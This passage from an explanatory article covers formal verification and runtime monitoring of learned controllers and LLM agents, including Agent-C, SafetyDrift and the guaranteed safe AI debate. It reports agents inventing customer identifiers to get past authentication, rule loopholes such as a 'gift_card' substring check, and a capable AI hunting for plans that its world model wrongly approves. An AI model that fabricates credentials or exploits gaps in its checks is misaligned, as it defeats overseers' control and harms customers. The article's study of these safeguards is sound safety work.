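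The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw skid marks, the aircraft might still veer off a runway that has them. The team measured how well the generator covered real examples, but this measurement cannot detect gaps in conditions for which nobody collected images. The latent numbers also have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting their range of −0.8 to 0.8 includes.

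#### Stochastic world models

Akinwande and colleagues designed their world models of September 2026 to fix this last problem. The state determines the shapes in the image, while latent numbers that stand for physical quantities, such as the lighting, adjust its appearance. A proof over a range of latent numbers is then a proof for a stated range of conditions. The new generators are also small and more accurate on images kept out of training. The table gives their structural similarity to the original images, where 1 means identical:

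| Task | Generator | Parameters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller copy of the GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

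In the proof, the lighting may take any value in its range at every step. Real light changes more slowly, so the proof covers some runs that would never happen, but it also covers a whole run in steady bad light. Unlike calculations from a confusion matrix, the proof doesn't require perception errors to be independent.

The most complete proof, which decided all 10,000 cells for emergency braking, uses one of the less accurate generators, a greyscale GAN with a similarity of only 0.449. The proof with the colour world model is unfinished, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify.

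The training images also came from simulated drives in which the controller knew the car's true state. States that a car reaches only because of perception errors may therefore be rare in the training data, although they matter most for safety. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generators match a real camera.

#### Matching the controller's actions

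Generated images that resemble the originals are useful only if the controller responds to both in the same way. Geng and colleagues therefore trained a generator to reproduce the controller's actions in addition to the original images. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, this reduced the average gap between runs with generated and original images from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of states. On a braking task the gap was still 4.45%, so a proof that the car stops with only a few centimetres to spare might not hold for the original images.

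One study used an image generator that had no latent variables and produced exactly one image for each state. This made the computed bounds on how well a run meets its specification 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, but as a result the proof doesn't cover any variation in lighting.

### Statistical bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a bound on the next run, without a model of the camera or the network. Suppose engineers make 99 calibration runs with the taxiing aircraft and record the largest perception error in each. They sort these errors, and the 95th smallest is 1.4 metres. The bound requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the 99 old runs and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. If they are, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability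 95%. In general, with $n$ calibration errors and $E_{(k)}$ the $k$th smallest,

$$\Pr\big(E_{\text{new}} \le E_{(k)}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The engineers can then repeat the runway proof, assuming a maximum error of 1.4 metres. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the error is within this bound, and the bound holds in at least 95% of new runs.

Engineers need to calibrate conformal prediction on whole runs, because a bound that holds for 95% of single images would hold throughout a run of 100 images only 0.6% of the time if the errors were independent. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For any one set of 99 runs, the true figure typically differs from it by about two percentage points. Even 95% is far too low for a safety requirement. A bound that fails at most once in a million runs needs at least 999,999 calibration runs,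 so conformal prediction does not avoid the difficulty of measuring very rare failures.

#### How a changed policy breaks the bound

Suppose the calibration runs used a controller that kept the aircraft within 2 metres of the centre line, where perception errors are small. Engineers then install a gentler controller, which lets the aircraft drift 6 metres away before correcting. From there the camera has a poor view of the centre line, and perception errors reach 4 metres. The perception network is the same, but the new controller leads to images that never appeared in calibration. The new runs are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the 1.4-metre bound fails.

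Engineers can even invalidate the bound by responding to it, for example by changing the steering policy because 1.4 metres seems too much. If the probability of any event differs by at most $d$ between the old runs and the new ones, the guarantee weakens from 95% to $95\% - d$. But estimating $d$ requires runs of the new policy, and it would be simpler to recalibrate with those runs.

The same method could bound the difference between a generated world and the original. Geng and colleagues compared runs from 20 starting states. If the next run is exchangeable with those 20, its gap would be no larger than the largest of the 20 gaps with probability 20/21, or about 95%. A proof with a safety margin larger than the largest of the 20 gaps would then apply to the original loop with the same probability.

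### A simple monitor that overrides the learned controller

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and prove something about a simpler program, called a monitor, that can overrule it. The monitor lets the controller act as long as a safe response would still be available afterwards, and takes over otherwise.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead, the safe response is to brake. Let $v$ be the speed, $\Delta$ the time between checks, $a$ the greatest acceleration the planner can command and $b$ the braking strength. To keep a distance of 1 metre, the monitor allows the planner to act only if

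$$d \;>\; v\Delta + \tfrac12 a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b} + 1.$$

The first two terms give the farthest distance the car can travel before the next check, and the third gives its stopping distance after that. At 10 m/s, with ten checks a second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is 12.6 metres.

If the inequality holds now, the car can still stop in time at the next check, whatever the planner does in between. If it doesn't hold, the monitor brakes, and the previous check ensured there was enough room to stop. The proof doesn't involve a neural network, so it remains valid when developers retrain the planner, whereas a conformal bound or an image generator would need to be validated again.

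The environment model is small, but it can still be wrong. On a wet road, with braking at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 23.2 metres to stop, so a monitor set for dry roads would act too late. Seshia and colleagues recommend proofs whose assumptions a system can check while running. A car could measure road grip and adjust the limit, but it gets no warning before a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. If the monitor uses the same object detector as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. A separate radar would make such a shared failure less likely.

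The fallback also has to be safe. Braking usually works at a crossing, but a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Overriding the planner changes which situations the car meets, so a conformal bound for a car with a monitor needs calibration runs with the monitor on.

### Rules over an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent's inputs are even harder to model than traffic. But the agent can change files or spend money only through tool calls, and these pass through ordinary code that can check them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies and found that this kind of run-time checking is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. A workflow can be checked in advance if its steps are fixed, but most agents choose their steps as they go. When one tool in the survey was used to check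 18 fixed workflows, 55% broke a rule about human approval.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. A typical rule requires one action before another, in the way that a calendar agent might have to check for conflicts before creating an event. A rule can also require that the earlier call met certain conditions, such as that a customer look-up succeeded.

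When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls. A logic solver then checks whether the longer record satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to propose something else. Kamath and colleagues proved that if the record satisfies the rules, it will still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C allows.

They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every agent conformed to the rules in every run. The last two columns count tasks completed without breaking a rule:

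| Model | Tasks | Runs that conformed without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is another study on τ-bench, with a much worse result. It used a language model instead of a logic solver to check each action of two small agents. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. According to the abstract, the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the introduction gives 94% as a share of runs, which is a weaker result. Agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. After three failed attempts, the system carried out the agent's last proposed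 action anyway. The planning and checking stages increased the amount of text processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

The survey calls this the most significant finding about enforcement. But such low success isn't inevitable, even for small models. With Agent-C, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 42% of the shop tasks within the rules, compared with 11% without it. The two studies define violations differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

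### Full conformance to weak rules

Kamath and colleagues describe Agent-C's results as "perfect safety", with 100% conformance and 0% harm. The harm rate adds no evidence beyond the conformance rate, because they counted harm only if an agent both broke the policy and completed a harmful task. An agent that never breaks the policy therefore has a harm rate of zero by definition.

Agents can also follow the rules and still do harm. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode. Kamath and colleagues' example rule requires the agent to look up an email address and find that it belongs to the owner of the order. An impostor who knows the customer's email address would pass this check. The rule also leaves out the name and postcode option, so it would reject a genuine customer who offers those details.

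Another policy limits refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formula for this policy accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so it could allow a refund to someone else's card unless the refund tool checks who owns it. The rules also apply only to tool calls, so an agent that has correctly looked up an order could still give the customer false information about it.

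Automatic translation can introduce further mistakes. In one test cited by the survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into formal language. Its output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may do much better. In a test with a small agent, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the same conformance and task completion as the hand-written ones. But equal benchmark scores don't prove that two sets of rules mean the same thing.

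### Markov models learned from traces

Rules like these forbid particular calls. A monitor can also use a Markov chain learned from earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later. The survey describes one such monitor, ProbGuard, which reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in a study of simulated household agents.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a chain with five levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on how sensitive the data is that the agent has read, how powerful its tools are, and whether its actions can be undone. If $P$ is the matrix of probabilities for moving from one level to another, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is

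$$\big[P^h\big]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

Each of four types of task had its own chain, fitted to runs of a Claude Sonnet agent. In communication tasks, even an agent at mild risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was under 5% whatever the agent's starting risk level. On 72 runs kept out of training, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs.

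These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task predicts violations almost as well:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

Across all these runs, raising an alarm on every task of the first two types would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%), with false alarms in 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor caught 95% of violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The chain can still add an estimate of when to intervene.

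The labels are also crude because they depend on which tools and files the agent used, so an email that properly removed private data could still count as a violation. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption, although a chain that also used the previous level gave the same detection results. Developers would need new data after changing the agent's model or prompts, as they would with a conformal bound.

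### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from particular machines to powerful AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. Seshia is a co-author, as is Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex and the stochastic world models.

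#### Is a complex system without a proof probably unsafe?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One argument for this view is that complex systems without proofs are probably unsafe. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous hidden fault. The chance that none of them has such a fault is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. Ordinary tests may never trigger the faults, but an intelligent opponent, or an AI looking for a way around its restrictions, would search for them.

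This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault, the system would have a 99.9% chance of having none. Aircraft and driverless cars have good safety records without a proof of the whole system, so the lack of a proof is weak evidence of danger. Supporters can reply that aircraft and cars operate where little is searching for their weaknesses, and that engineers could learn from early failures. The argument is therefore stronger for a highly capable AI with an incentive to find loopholes than for a driverless car.

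#### Can anyone validate the world model?

The most serious objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to get strong guarantees against the most worrying threats. For example, a proof that an AI's instructions to a laboratory can't lead to a dangerous disease would need a world model that includes human biology.

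A powerful AI that searches through many plans could also make the model's errors more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. An AI that considers 10,000 dangerous plans would find about ten that pass. If breaking safety rules makes a plan more effective, the AI may prefer one of those ten to any safe plan. The model's overall error rate is then a poor guide to the risk.

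Supporters have three main replies:

- A world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes every possible outcome along with some impossible ones. This is logically sound, but it leads back to the problem that Seshia and colleagues described, in which a loose model produces too many false alarms to be useful.
- Proofs can begin in narrow domains, where experts can test the model. This works better, as the runway and braking examples show, but such proofs don't cover a general-purpose agent.
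- A system can compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree. This helps if errors show up early and the fallback works. It doesn't help if the first visible error is already a disaster.

Critics can also examine a written world model, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often remain unstated. This is an advantage even when the guarantee is weak.

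#### Present state

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's original plan was for experts and AI systems to write a world model and a specification for one use, such as balancing an electricity grid. An AI would then propose a controller and a proof. The verified result would act as a gatekeeper, allowing only actions that the proof covers.

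Published results still fall far short of the wider ambition. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks performed by language-model agents. They also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest of four certainty levels, mostly because each claim rested on one or two studies in narrow domains. For physical systems, the complete proof for emergency braking covered only one car, one stationary obstacle and a generated camera image. Faster provers could make larger proofs practical, but checking the generated images against a real camera would still require measurements on the road.
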